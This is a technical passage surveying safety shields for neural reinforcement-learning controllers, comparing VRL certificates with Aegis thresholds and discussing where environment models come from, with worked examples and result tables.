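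$$\begin{aligned} E(s) &> 0 && \text{for every } s \in S_u \\ E(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every } s \in S_0 \\ E(s') - E(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every step from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } P \end{aligned}$$

The system starts with $E$ at or below zero (the second condition), and $E$ never increases while the program is in control (the third), so it stays at or below zero. Every unsafe state has $E$ above zero (the first condition), so the system never reaches one. The states with $E(s) \le 0$ therefore form an invariant set, which Zhu and colleagues call $\varphi$.

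The designer chooses the highest degree that $E$ may have, usually 4, and a solver looks for the coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 in the pendulum's two variables has 15 coefficients. If two polynomials satisfy the three conditions, so does any weighted average of them. The acceptable coefficients therefore form a convex set, which standard optimisation software can search efficiently. When the search fails, the program may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might have worked.

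When a proof fails, VRL tries a smaller problem. It picks a starting state that no certificate covers yet and draws a region around it, initially large enough to include all the starting states. It fits a program for the starting states in that region and tries to certify the program. If this fails, it halves the region's radius and tries again. If it succeeds, it stores the program with its certified set and looks for another uncovered starting state. The process ends when the certified sets cover every starting state.

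Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system that behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

$$\dot{x} = y, \qquad \dot{y} = -0.6y - x - x^3 + c$$

The system starts with $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5 and $y$ between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The certificate for the first program, $0.39x - 1.41y$, did not cover the starting state (2.249, 2). VRL then fitted a second program, $0.88x - 2.34y$, around that state, and the two certified sets together covered all the starting states. The finished fallback uses the first program inside the first set and the second program elsewhere in the second set. This is safe because each program keeps the system inside its own set, so the system never leaves their union.

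The process may never end, since the regions can become arbitrarily small, but it produced a shield for every system Zhu and colleagues tested.

### The override rule

While the system runs, the shield uses the environment model to predict the state that the network's command would produce. If that state lies outside $\varphi$, which here includes all the certified sets, the shield overrides the command with $P(s)$. This is the shield from the invariant argument, with $\varphi$ as the invariant set and $P$ as the fallback policy, so the same proof applies. VRL queries the network to choose a convenient fallback, but once the certificate exists, safety does not depend on how well the fallback imitates the network, though a poor imitation would cause more overrides.

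The guarantee depends on the environment model. Zhu and colleagues calculate each step by assuming the rate of change stays constant over the time step, and they note that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. The third condition can allow for disturbances when the fallback is in control, but the pseudocode for the running shield checks a single predicted state rather than every state a disturbance could cause.

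### Results for VRL

Zhu and colleagues tested VRL on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. In seven of the simpler ones, including a satellite, a motor and a data-centre cooling system, the network never violated the safety specification and the shield never intervened. The table gives results for the other eight. Its last two columns show the average number of steps each system took to settle into a steady state, first with the shielded network and then with the fallback program alone.

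| System | Variables | Violations without shield | Overrides | Added running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
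| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented all of these violations and left most of the control to the networks. Each system received 5 million commands over its 1,000 runs, so the cart-pole's shield replaced about one command in 2,800. The shielded network settled faster than the fallback alone on all 15 systems, and more than three times as fast for the self-driving car. Building a shield took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes, compared with 15 to 20 minutes to train each network.

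The oscillator's shield was the exception, overriding nearly 2% of all commands. Its network was also the worst of the 15 at staying safe. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the shield's overrides prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the rest to the scoring formula. Because this network was so often unsafe, the penalty for unsafe states outweighed the reward for resembling the network, and the fitted program differed more from it. Imitation therefore works less well when a controller is often unsafe and most needs a shield.

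In the eight-car platoon, the shield overrode the network only in states that were actually unsafe. There were 27 times as many overrides as violations because, after the shield corrected one command, the network often issued another unsafe one at the next step, and kept doing so until the cars reached a part of the state space it could handle.

Permissiveness also depends on the polynomial's degree. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree from 4 to 8, overrides fell by 24% for the pendulum and 4% for the self-driving car, since a higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger certified set. But the added running time for the car rose from 7% to 27%, and the solver found no degree-8 certificate for the eight-car platoon within two hours.

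These results show that VRL's shields were permissive, but they don't show that this was because the certified fallbacks resembled the network. Showing that would require comparing them with shields whose certified fallbacks were built without the network, which Zhu and colleagues did not do.

### Aegis: building the fallback without the policy

Aegis replaces the polynomial with a comparison of two commands. Its shield has the form

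$$K(s) = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n, \qquad \sigma(s,c) = \begin{cases} K(s) & \text{if } |c - K(s)| > \lambda \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the state variables, $K$ is the linear fallback policy and $\lambda$ is a threshold. For a quadcopter with attitude angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, Shi and colleagues give $K = -0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$ and $\lambda = 0.59$. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\omega$ is 0.2, the fallback's command is about −0.50, so the shield passes any command between −1.09 and 0.09 and replaces all others with −0.50. VRL's shield for the quadcopter evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms at every step.

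Aegis first estimates a linear model of the environment by making small changes to states and commands and measuring their effects. It then computes a starting point for $K$ with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that minimises the cost

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(s_t^{\top} Q\, s_t + c_t^{\top} R\, c_t\right)$$

The user chooses the matrices $Q$, which penalizes deviation from the desired state, and $R$, which penalizes large commands. For a linear model, the policy that minimizes the total penalty is a linear function of the state, which fits the form of $K$. However, the regulator does not account for which states are unsafe, so its policy may drive the system through one on the way to the target.

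To check for this, Aegis computes the maximal output admissible set, which contains every starting state from which the linear policy never leads to an unsafe state:

$$X = \{\, s_0 \in S_0 : s_t \text{ is safe for all } t \ge 0 \text{ under } K \,\}$$

The definition covers infinitely many steps, but the computation can stop early. The specification consists of linear limits, such as a maximum angle. For each limit, the software calculates how far the system could exceed it at the next step if it had obeyed all the limits until then. This is a linear programming problem, which existing solvers can handle quickly. If no limit can be exceeded, later steps can bring no new violations, and the set is complete. Otherwise, the software adds the new restrictions and examines the following step. In some cases this process never ends and Aegis produces no shield, although Shi and colleagues did not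 encounter such a case.

If $X$ contains all the starting states, the linear policy is verified. Otherwise, the missing starting states are counterexamples, and Aegis uses them to improve $K$. It runs the linear model from each counterexample, perturbs the coefficients slightly in both directions, and moves them in the direction that earns more reward. It then recomputes $X$ and repeats this until there are no counterexamples.

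Shi and colleagues leave the neural policy out of this step because, they argue, a fallback that imitates an unsafe policy may copy its unsafe behaviour. They guide the fallback with the environment's reward function instead, since it usually penalises unsafe states. For a proprietary controller, the vendor's reward function may be as closed as the weights, in which case an integrator would have to write one. It would only have to steer the fallback towards safety, which is much easier than specifying everything the product should do well.

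### Tuning the threshold

The neural policy enters when Aegis chooses $\lambda$. A small threshold causes many overrides, and a large one lets unsafe commands through. Shi and colleagues look for the value that minimises

$$\log(V + 1) - \frac{V^{*}}{I + 1}$$

where $V$ is the number of violations, $I$ is the number of overrides and $V^{*}$ is the number of overrides that prevented a violation. Aegis has to obtain these counts from new runs for each candidate threshold.

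Because these runs are resource-intensive, Aegis uses Bayesian optimization, a search method designed to need few evaluations. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the thresholds tested so far. The model predicts the score of every untested threshold and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Aegis then tests the threshold with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, updates the model and repeats.

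The formula penalises violations without ruling them out. With natural logarithms, one violation adds 0.69 to the score, while the second term can lower it by almost 1. A threshold with one violation and 90% necessary overrides scores about −0.21, while one with no violations and 10% necessary overrides scores −0.10, so the search would select the less safe threshold. An integrator could avoid this by discarding every threshold with a violation before comparing the rest.

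### Results for Aegis

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with VRL on eight simulated systems: a quadcopter, a four-car platoon, and two versions each of a cart-pole, a pendulum and a self-driving car. They ran each policy 1,000 times from random starting states, for 5,000 steps each time. The table gives averages over the eight systems.

| Measure | Neural policy alone | With VRL shield | With Aegis shield |
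|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 runs | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides per 1,000 runs | – | 473 | 313 |
| Time to synthesize the shield | – | 337 s | 112 s |
| Added running time | – | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | – | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |

Aegis needed fewer overrides than VRL on every system, but one of the cart-poles accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total difference. Aegis needed 1,133 overrides on that cart-pole, compared with 1,941 for VRL, and 17 on the platoon, compared with 18. Aegis's synthesis time also stayed fairly stable as the networks got larger, while VRL's rose sharply.

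The comparison casts some doubt on the value of a fallback that resembles the policy, because Aegis intervened less than VRL even though only VRL fits its fallback to the network. The two methods also use different switching rules, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fallback from the effect of the rule. Still, there is stronger evidence that tuning the switching rule reduces overrides than that imitating the policy does.

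The shield slowed the neural policies considerably. On average, the unshielded policies needed 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, the policies with Aegis shields needed 23.6, and the linear policies alone needed 25.1. The shielded systems thus lost 87% of the neural policies' advantage over the linear fallback. This slowdown is hard to reconcile with the small number of overrides. There were only 313 per 1,000 runs, so each would have to delay the system by about 33 steps to account for the 10.3 extra steps per run. Shi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a general trade-off between safety and stability, but do not explain how so few overrides could have such a large effect. VRL's results can't be used to check this, because Zhu and colleagues report settling times for shielded networks and fallback programs, but not for unshielded networks.

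Shi and colleagues also removed parts of Aegis to see how much each contributed. With the regulator's original policy as the fallback and no refinement on counterexamples, there were 43 violations per 1,000 runs. With the refined fallback but random thresholds, there were 117 violations and 642 overrides.

A shield with a random threshold therefore led to more violations than the 79 that occurred with no shield. Shi and colleagues explain that a badly chosen threshold makes the shield too aggressive or too lenient, but this cannot be the whole explanation. A shield that never intervened would leave the bare policy's 79 violations, and one that always intervened would leave the verified linear policy in control, with no violations if the model is accurate. More than 79 violations can arise only when control passes back and forth between the two policies. Similarly, a driver who steers left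 around an obstacle and an instructor who steers right are both safe, but a car that alternates between them may hit it. Shi and colleagues also note that an override puts the system on a new path, where it may face dangers it would not otherwise have met.

### A certificate compared with a tuned threshold

Neither shield had any violations in these tests, but only VRL has a proof that covers the network and the shield together. Aegis verifies that its linear policy is safe when it controls the system from the start. Once the shield passes the network's commands, the system can reach states that the linear policy would never have led to. The verification does not cover whether the linear policy can recover from those states, and the shield does not check, because it compares the two commands without predicting their effects.

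| | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| How synthesis uses the policy | To fit the fallback | To choose the threshold |
| When the shield overrides | The predicted next state is outside the certified set | The command differs from the fallback's by more than $\lambda$ |
| What the running shield needs | Environment model, polynomial and fallback | Fallback and threshold |
| Evidence that the shielded system is safe | Proof for any policy, given the model | Simulated runs with one policy |
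| After a change of policy | Safety is unaffected, but overrides may increase | The threshold needs new tests |

Test runs give weaker assurance than a proof, even for the policy tested. If 1,000 runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the simulated environment and to starting states drawn in the same way. A new version of the policy may behave differently near the threshold, so an integrator would have to repeat the tests after every update from the vendor.

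### Proving a threshold safe

Aegis's rule could have a proof of its own, although Shi and colleagues do not pursue one. Whenever the shield passes a command, that command differs from the fallback's by at most $\lambda$. Whenever it overrides, the difference is zero. The command that reaches the actuators is therefore always

$$K(s_t) + w_t \qquad \text{with } |w_t| \le \lambda$$

The neural policy thus has the same effect as a disturbance of limited size acting on the linear policy. Control engineers have long designed for disturbances of this kind. With Aegis's linear model, the system moves according to

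$$s_{t+1} = M s_t + N w_t$$

where $M$ describes the environment and the linear policy together, and $N$ describes how an extra command changes the state. The proof needs a set $Z$ of safe states that contains all the starting states and satisfies

$$M s + N w \in Z \quad \text{for every } s \in Z \text{ and every } |w| \le \lambda$$

If such a set exists, the system can never leave it, whatever the neural policy does. This is the same invariant argument as before, with the policy's possible actions treated as part of the disturbance.

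A system with one variable shows how this works. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, which must stay between −1 and 1, and let $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + c_t$, so that without control the error grows by 20% at each step. The fallback is $K(x) = -0.7x$, which halves the error at each step. Under the shield, the system follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t$$

If the system starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the first term is at most 0.5 in size, so the system is certain to stay in the safe range if $\lambda$ is at most 0.5.

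Suppose an integrator tunes the threshold by testing and arrives at 0.6. The vendor's policy commands $-1.2x$, which brings the error to zero in one step. This command never differs from the fallback's by more than 0.5, so the shield never intervenes and no test shows a violation. Then the vendor issues a flawed update, which commands $-0.7x + 0.6$. This differs from the fallback's command by exactly 0.6, so the shield passes every command. Starting from zero, the error becomes 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is a violation. A threshold of 0.5 would have made the shield override all of these commands.

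The largest threshold for which a proof exists depends on the environment model, the fallback and the specification, so an engineer can compute it without running the policy. Errors in the environment model would count as a further disturbance and lower this threshold.

A proven threshold still blocks some safe commands. In the example, when $x$ is zero, a shield that predicts the next state could pass any command between −1 and 1, but the shield with the threshold of 0.5 passes only those between −0.5 and 0.5. In general, for a given set $Z$, a shield that checks the predicted state passes every command that a threshold proven with $Z$ would pass, because the proof requires every passed command to keep the system in $Z$. Some of Aegis's advantage over VRL in the number of overrides may therefore come from thresholds that are too loose to prove safe.

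A fallback that resembles the policy would be more useful here than in Aegis as published. When the threshold must be small, the shield will constantly override a policy that differs much from the fallback. An integrator could fit the fallback to the vendor's policy as VRL does, verify it as Aegis does, and then compute the largest safe threshold. Safety would not depend on how closely the fallback matches the policy, so the integrator would not have to repeat the proof when the vendor updates the policy.

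### Limits and newer methods

Aegis requires the safe states to form a convex region, meaning a straight line between two safe states never passes through an unsafe one. Limits on speed or angle satisfy this, but an obstacle in the middle of a room does not. Shi and colleagues write that VRL has the same limitation, which seems to be a misreading. In VRL, the acceptable polynomial coefficients form a convex set, but the certified region can have any shape that a polynomial of the chosen degree can describe. In one test, Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle that a car had to avoid. Aegis also assumes that the environment is close to linear.

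Both methods suit systems with few state variables. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

coefficients. For the 16 variables of the eight-car platoon, this comes to 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8, which helps to explain why the solver ran out of time. VRL's largest test had 18 variables and Aegis's had 7. Shi and colleagues mention a method by Xiong and colleagues that handles hundreds of variables but occasionally lets unsafe commands through.

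A controller that reads camera images is harder to query. The shield can work with a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, but to query the controller at a chosen state, the integrator must produce the image the camera would record there. Shi and colleagues leave images and video to future work.

Some newer methods do not query the policy. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the designer starts from a description of all the commands that a proof permits, and the user typically supplies a fallback for each application. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical conditions, can also supply the fallback by finding any command that the description permits. That command is safe but need not resemble what the policy would choose.

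*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) deals with safety specifications that change while the system runs, as when a robot discovers new obstacles. Corsi and colleagues report that their shields took a few minutes to prepare in advance, and then between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to adapt at each step. Computing a new shield from scratch at each step was up to five times slower. A few seconds per step would be too slow for a quadcopter or a car at speed.

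Other shields use more than the policy's final commands. Those in *Follow the STARs*, for example, use the probabilities that a policy assigns to its commands. They are guaranteed to reduce expected reward very little if the system can travel between any two states from which the requirement is still achievable. A vehicle that can only move towards a wall does not meet this condition. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) verifies the network itself to find potentially unsafe regions. Activating the shield only in those regions considerably reduced runtime overhead in two robot-navigation tests. An integrator with only query access could look for such regions by sampling, but no finite number of samples can prove that the policy is safe everywhere else.

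## Where the model of the environment comes from

A shield that has access only to a policy's inputs and outputs still needs a model of the environment. VRL's shields use one at every step, and Shi and colleagues used one to verify Aegis's fallback policies, so an error in the model undermines either shield. Even without knowledge of the network, a buyer needs to know how hard the vehicle brakes.

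The model can be crude as long as it omits no possible outcome. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the usual model as a "safety abstraction", which contains the minimum needed to guarantee safety, often with pessimistic assumptions about the rest. The water tank's model, for example, does not have to predict when people will run a bath.

Models differ in how well they cover states the machine has never visited. Good physical equations cover all of them. A simulator covers the states someone thinks to try, and a log of past operation covers only the states that occurred.

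### Physical equations with bounded disturbances

The strongest source is a set of equations that engineers already trust, together with limits on whatever the equations leave out. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* uses this form, which in the notation of the earlier sections is

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, c_t, w_t), \qquad w_t \in D$$

Here $w_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, and $D$ contains every disturbance the designer considers possible. $\mathrm{Post}(s,c)$ is the set of states that $F$ produces as the disturbance ranges over $D$.

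Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall is on a wet floor and may slide one unit further than its speed in any step in which it moves. A vehicle at speed 3 that brakes at every step now covers up to 3 units, then up to 2, and then stops, so it needs a gap of 5 instead of 3. At speed 2 it needs a gap of 2 instead of 1. The shield overrides more commands, but it guarantees safety as long as no slide exceeds one unit.

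The designer has to choose the limit. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe* points out that limits must be tight to keep the shield from becoming too conservative. But tight limits can't accommodate large changes to the machine, such as worn-out brakes, even if they cover a wet floor.

### Simulators that can start in any state

Even if nobody has usable equations, a simulator may be available. The most useful kind is a settable simulator, which can start in any state the designer chooses. The designer can place a simulated vehicle at a gap of 1 and a speed of 3, try all three commands and observe three crashes. For the version with 4,000 states and no disturbances, trying each command once in every state would take 12,000 trials and give the complete model.

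Many systems cannot be started from an arbitrary state. Brorholt and colleagues assume that each run must begin in a fixed initial state, so the only way to learn about a dangerous state is to steer the system into it. Goodall and Belardinelli note that standard reinforcement learning does not assume access to arbitrary states.

When states vary continuously, the designer cannot try them all. Aegis instead tests the environment around a single state and extends the results to other states by assuming that the environment is approximately linear. With $f$ as the environment's rate of change, the model is

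$$f(s,c) \approx A s + B c$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how strongly each state variable and each command affects the rate of change. Aegis estimates them by numerical differentiation:

1. It takes a state $s_0$ and a command $c_0$, ideally at an equilibrium, where the system stays still.
2. It chooses a small number $\epsilon$.
3. For each state variable, it evaluates $f$ once with the variable raised by $\epsilon$ and once with it lowered by $\epsilon$. It divides the difference between the results by $2\epsilon$, which gives one column of $A$.
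4. It does the same for each command variable to obtain the columns of $B$.

In symbols, let $s_0^{+j}$ and $s_0^{-j}$ be the state with its $j$-th variable raised or lowered by $\epsilon$, and let $c_0^{+k}$ and $c_0^{-k}$ be the command changed in the same way. With $A_j$ for column $j$ of $A$ and $B_k$ for column $k$ of $B$,

$$A_j \approx \frac{f(s_0^{+j}, c_0) - f(s_0^{-j}, c_0)}{2\epsilon}, \qquad B_k \approx \frac{f(s_0, c_0^{+k}) - f(s_0, c_0^{-k})}{2\epsilon}$$

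A pendulum with two state variables and one command needs six evaluations. The four-car platoon, with seven state variables and four commands, needs 22. None of these evaluations involves the neural policy, so the integrator could do this step before the vendor delivers the controller.

The method requires changing the state by a tiny, exact amount $\epsilon$, which Shi and colleagues set to $1.49 \times 10^{-10}$. That is easy in software, but nobody can position a real pendulum so precisely, and measurement noise would ruin the result. If each measured rate of change could be wrong by 0.001, an entry of $A$ could be wrong by $0.001/\epsilon$, or almost 7 million. Tests on real equipment would need much larger changes to the state. Although Aegis can treat the environment as an unknown function, in practice this version needs an existing simulator.

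### Accuracy near one operating point

To check the inferred models, Shi and colleagues ran each of their eight systems for 5,000 steps with the original dynamics and with the inferred ones, and compared the states. The average error was $3.2 \times 10^{-8}$ when Aegis inferred the model at a random starting state and $5.3 \times 10^{-10}$ at an equilibrium. The quadcopter had the largest error, $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. These figures are labeled mean squared errors in the paper's text but mean absolute errors in the table caption. If they are squared errors, the average of $3.2 \times 10^{-8}$ corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.0002, which is still small.

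These errors were measured only in the states that the test runs visited. In the main experiments, the systems took an average of 13 to 25 steps to reach a steady state. If the test runs settled as quickly, nearly all of the 5,000 steps were close to the steady state, where a linear model works best.

The Duffing oscillator from the VRL experiments shows how badly a linear model can fail further away. Its restoring force is $-x - x^3$. At $x = 0$, numerical differentiation recovers the slope of $-1$ almost perfectly, so the linear model predicts a force of $-x$. The table compares the two forces near rest, at the edge of the starting range and at the safety limit.

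| Position $x$ | True force | Force in the linear model | True force divided by model force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.101 | −0.1 | 1.01 |
| 2.5 | −18.1 | −2.5 | 7.25 |
| 5 | −130 | −5 | 26 |

The slope at zero is already correct, so more precise differentiation would not help. The missing term is negligible there, but a shield needs an accurate model near the safety limit. Shi and colleagues leave a broader class of nonlinear systems to future work.

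A designer who uses a linear approximation can compensate for its error by adding a safety margin at least as large. The shield in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe* tightens its constraints this way. Calculating the margin requires an upper bound on the curvature of the true dynamics, which measurements around a single state cannot provide.

### Logs of past operation

An integrator without equations or a simulator may still have records of the machine at work. Each entry contains a state, a command and the state that followed. If the log contains command $c$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,c)$ times, and state $s'$ followed $n(s,c,s')$ times, the simplest estimate of the probability is

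$$\hat P(s' \mid s,c) = \frac{n(s,c,s')}{n(s,c)}$$

An estimate from a few entries may be far from the truth, so some methods replace it with an interval. Hoeffding's inequality, which Brorholt and colleagues use for one of their estimators, implies that the true probability lies within

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,n(s,c)}}$$

of the estimate, except with probability $\delta$. The result is a model with a range for each probability. If the range for the risk of a command is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield assumes the worst case and blocks the command. An optimistic shield assumes the best case and passes it.

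Estimating the probability of a rare failure accurately requires a very long log. Suppose the vehicle's brakes failed once in 1,000 recorded attempts, and let $\delta$ be 0.001. Then $\eta$ is about 0.06, so a robust shield has to allow for the possibility that the brakes fail on 6% of attempts. Shrinking $\eta$ to 0.001 would take 3.8 million attempts. Statistical methods designed for rare events give a tighter bound, but the upper limit would still be around 1%, ten times the observed rate.

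A log may also lack the most important entries. A careful controller rarely brakes hard close to a wall, so its log contains little about the states that determine the boundary of the invariant set. Someone has to generate the missing entries, and Brorholt and colleagues object that collecting the data before computing a shield leaves the system unprotected during collection.

The method also assumes that the designer knows which states can follow each command, even if the probabilities are unknown. The model gives probability zero to any outcome not on the designer's list. If nobody listed brake failure as a possible outcome, the intervals for the other outcomes offer no protection against it.

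### Learning while the machine runs

Several methods collect the data and improve the shield at the same time. The table shows how much assurance each gives. None guarantees safety with certainty, and all allow unsafe events during learning.

| Method | What it learns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Shielding* | An automaton that imitates the environment | None; experiments measured fewer unsafe events |
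| Brorholt and colleagues | Transition probabilities | Probabilistic limits on model error with one estimator; otherwise measured |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The expected future cost of each command | A bound on average cost that depends on the accuracy of the estimate |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, known probabilities | A recovery policy | Probabilistic, from the start of training |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, estimated probabilities | A recovery policy and a model | Probabilistic, once there is enough data |
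| Goodall and Belardinelli, no model | A recovery policy and a risk estimate | Only once learning has converged |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, deep learning | Neural networks for all of these | Measured, unless the learned model is accurate |

The oldest of these methods, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* from 2022, assumes no prior knowledge of the environment. It records each sequence of inputs with its result and arranges the sequences in a tree. The RPNI algorithm then merges branches that appear to behave alike, turning the tree into a small automaton. The method computes a shield from the automaton and updates both as training continues.

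Merging allows the shield to block a command that nobody has tried in exactly the same circumstances. From a gap of 7 at rest, the vehicle reaches the same state, (4,2), whether it accelerates twice immediately or waits a step first. If the algorithm has merged these two histories, and a command led to disaster after one of them, the shield treats that command as unsafe after the other too. The original RPNI algorithm merges branches unless it finds evidence against doing so, which often made safe commands look unsafe early in training. The 2022 version requires a long matching example before it merges two branches.

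This shield also permits every command it has no experience of, since blocking them all would stop exploration. In the vehicle example, all three commands at (1,3) lead to a crash, but the shield treats each one as potentially safe until the vehicle has tried it. Unless merging reveals the danger sooner, the vehicle has to crash three times before the shield blocks the acceleration that leads to (1,3). The algorithm also assumes that the same inputs, including observed influences such as the water flowing into a tank, always produce the same result. A brake that occasionally fails without warning violates this assumption.

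Brorholt and colleagues begin with the list of possible transitions and estimate their probabilities during training. In their standard setting, the program updates the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes, or training runs. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking a random command, even one the shield would block. Without this, an early shield that blocks too much could prevent the agent from ever collecting evidence that a blocked command is safe.

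They tested the method on five simulated tasks, where the shield normally permitted a command if the risk over the next 100 steps could be kept to 5%. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. The policy trained without a shield was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, and the policy trained with the learned shield was unsafe in 0.0%. In another, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, and the learned shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9%. The average reward also fell, from 9.57 to 5.12 in the first task and from 30.35 to 8.27 in the second.

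The method did worse on aircraft collision avoidance, where 8.3% of episodes with the final policy were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found an imperfect route and gathered most of its data there. The intervals for unexplored states stayed wide, so the robust shield treated those states as riskier and kept the agent on the familiar route. When the program updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose to 12.9%. These results come from an estimator that has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. The estimator based on Hoeffding's inequality has such a guarantee, but it needed more data and sometimes failed to produce a precise enough model.

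Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the model with a cost critic, a function that estimates the lowest expected total cost achievable after a command:

$$Q^{*}(s,c) = \min_{\pi:\, \pi(s)=c} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{total future cost}\right]$$

Later costs count less toward the total. Each state has a cost budget. If the policy's mix of commands would exceed the budget on average, the shield raises the probability of the command with the lowest estimated cost. With a budget of 0.5, a policy may therefore choose a command with a cost of 1 in half of cases, as long as its alternative has a cost of 0. This is reasonable for fuel or wear, but it is a weak guarantee if a cost of 1 stands for a collision. The method is also hard to add to a finished product, because the policy must supply both a probability and a share of the budget for each command.

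A recovery policy is easier to add to a closed controller. In Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG, one policy pursues the task while a second, the recovery policy, learns only to minimise the probability of a violation. The shield passes the task policy's command if the recovery policy could still keep the risk low afterwards. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes over. Their proof that the total risk stays within the limit holds for any task policy, but it assumes that the shield calculates the risk correctly.

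If the probabilities have to be learned, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the calculation is reliable with high probability after the system has visited every pair of state and command about

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^{2} |S| \,\ln\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

times, up to a constant factor. $H$ is the number of steps within which a dangerous command reveals itself, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and commands, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the calculation is wrong. Consider the vehicle with gaps from 0 to 7, which has 32 states and three commands. With $H = 3$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 22 million visits to each pair.

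The formula gives an amount of data that is sure to be enough, though far less may do in practice. It requires data on every pair, including accelerating at (1,3), which always ends in a crash. Collecting this data on a real machine would cause many of the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent. Crashes in a simulator would not matter, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulator.

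### One failed brake command

A guarantee proved on a model does not cover events that the model excludes. The vehicle's invariant set rests on the assumption that every brake command works, so the shield allows the vehicle to reach a gap of 3 at speed 3, from which three consecutive brake commands stop it at the wall.

If the first of these commands has no effect, the speed stays at 3 and the gap falls to 0. Even if the next brake command works, the speed only falls to 2 and the vehicle hits the wall. The shield applied its rule correctly at every step, but a single brake failure that its model left out was enough to cause the crash.

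The same failure at a gap of 10 would have been harmless, because the vehicle would have reached (7,3), well inside the invariant set. The danger is greatest at the edge of the set, and a highly permissive shield lets the controller go right up to that edge. A controller that often does so is more exposed to errors in the model than one that stays farther inside the set.

The designer can build in a reserve. If the model allows one brake failure per run, the state must also record whether the failure has already happened. In the worst case, it happens on the first attempt, when the vehicle is fastest. The vehicle then travels $v$ units without slowing down before it starts its normal stop, so it needs a gap of

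$$g \ge v + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

This comes to 1, 3 and 6 at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, compared with 0, 1 and 3 in the original model. Each further failure adds another $v$ units. The designer must decide how many failures to allow, because a model with unlimited failures would keep the vehicle at a standstill.

### Checking that the model still fits

A model that is accurate at first can also become wrong as brakes wear, loads change, and engineers replace parts. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe* deals with known changes of this kind. It treats the shield as one of several linked design models of the machine and checks that they are all consistent. If an engineer enters a new mass in one model, a rule updates the mass used by the shield to match.

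The experiment used a simulated vehicle that steers among ten circular obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield requires the vehicle to keep at least its braking distance,

$$\text{distance to obstacle} \ge \frac{m\,v^{2}}{2F_b}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ is the speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ is the maximum braking force. The policies trained with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, which gives a braking distance of 1 at a speed of 2. If the braking force drops to 0.5, the true braking distance is 4, but an outdated shield still reserves only 1.

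The researchers varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the maximum braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran five trained policies for 100 episodes in each setting. With an outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high. After the shield received the correct values, there were no collisions in any setting.

The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Training the policy further improved its performance at high accelerating forces but made little difference in many other settings. This is encouraging for a buyer who can update the shield but not the policy. The paper attributes the small effect of further training partly to the simple, noise-free simulation, and predicts larger effects in more complex systems.

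This check compares the shield with design data, not its predictions with measurements from the running machine, so it would miss brakes that had worn without anyone recording the change. The paper measures the shielded policy's reward, how often it reaches the goal and how often the shield intervenes. These figures show whether the policy still performs well, but they are poor evidence about the model's accuracy. When the mass was lower or the engine stronger, the shield intervened more often, even though it had the correct values and performance stayed the same or improved.

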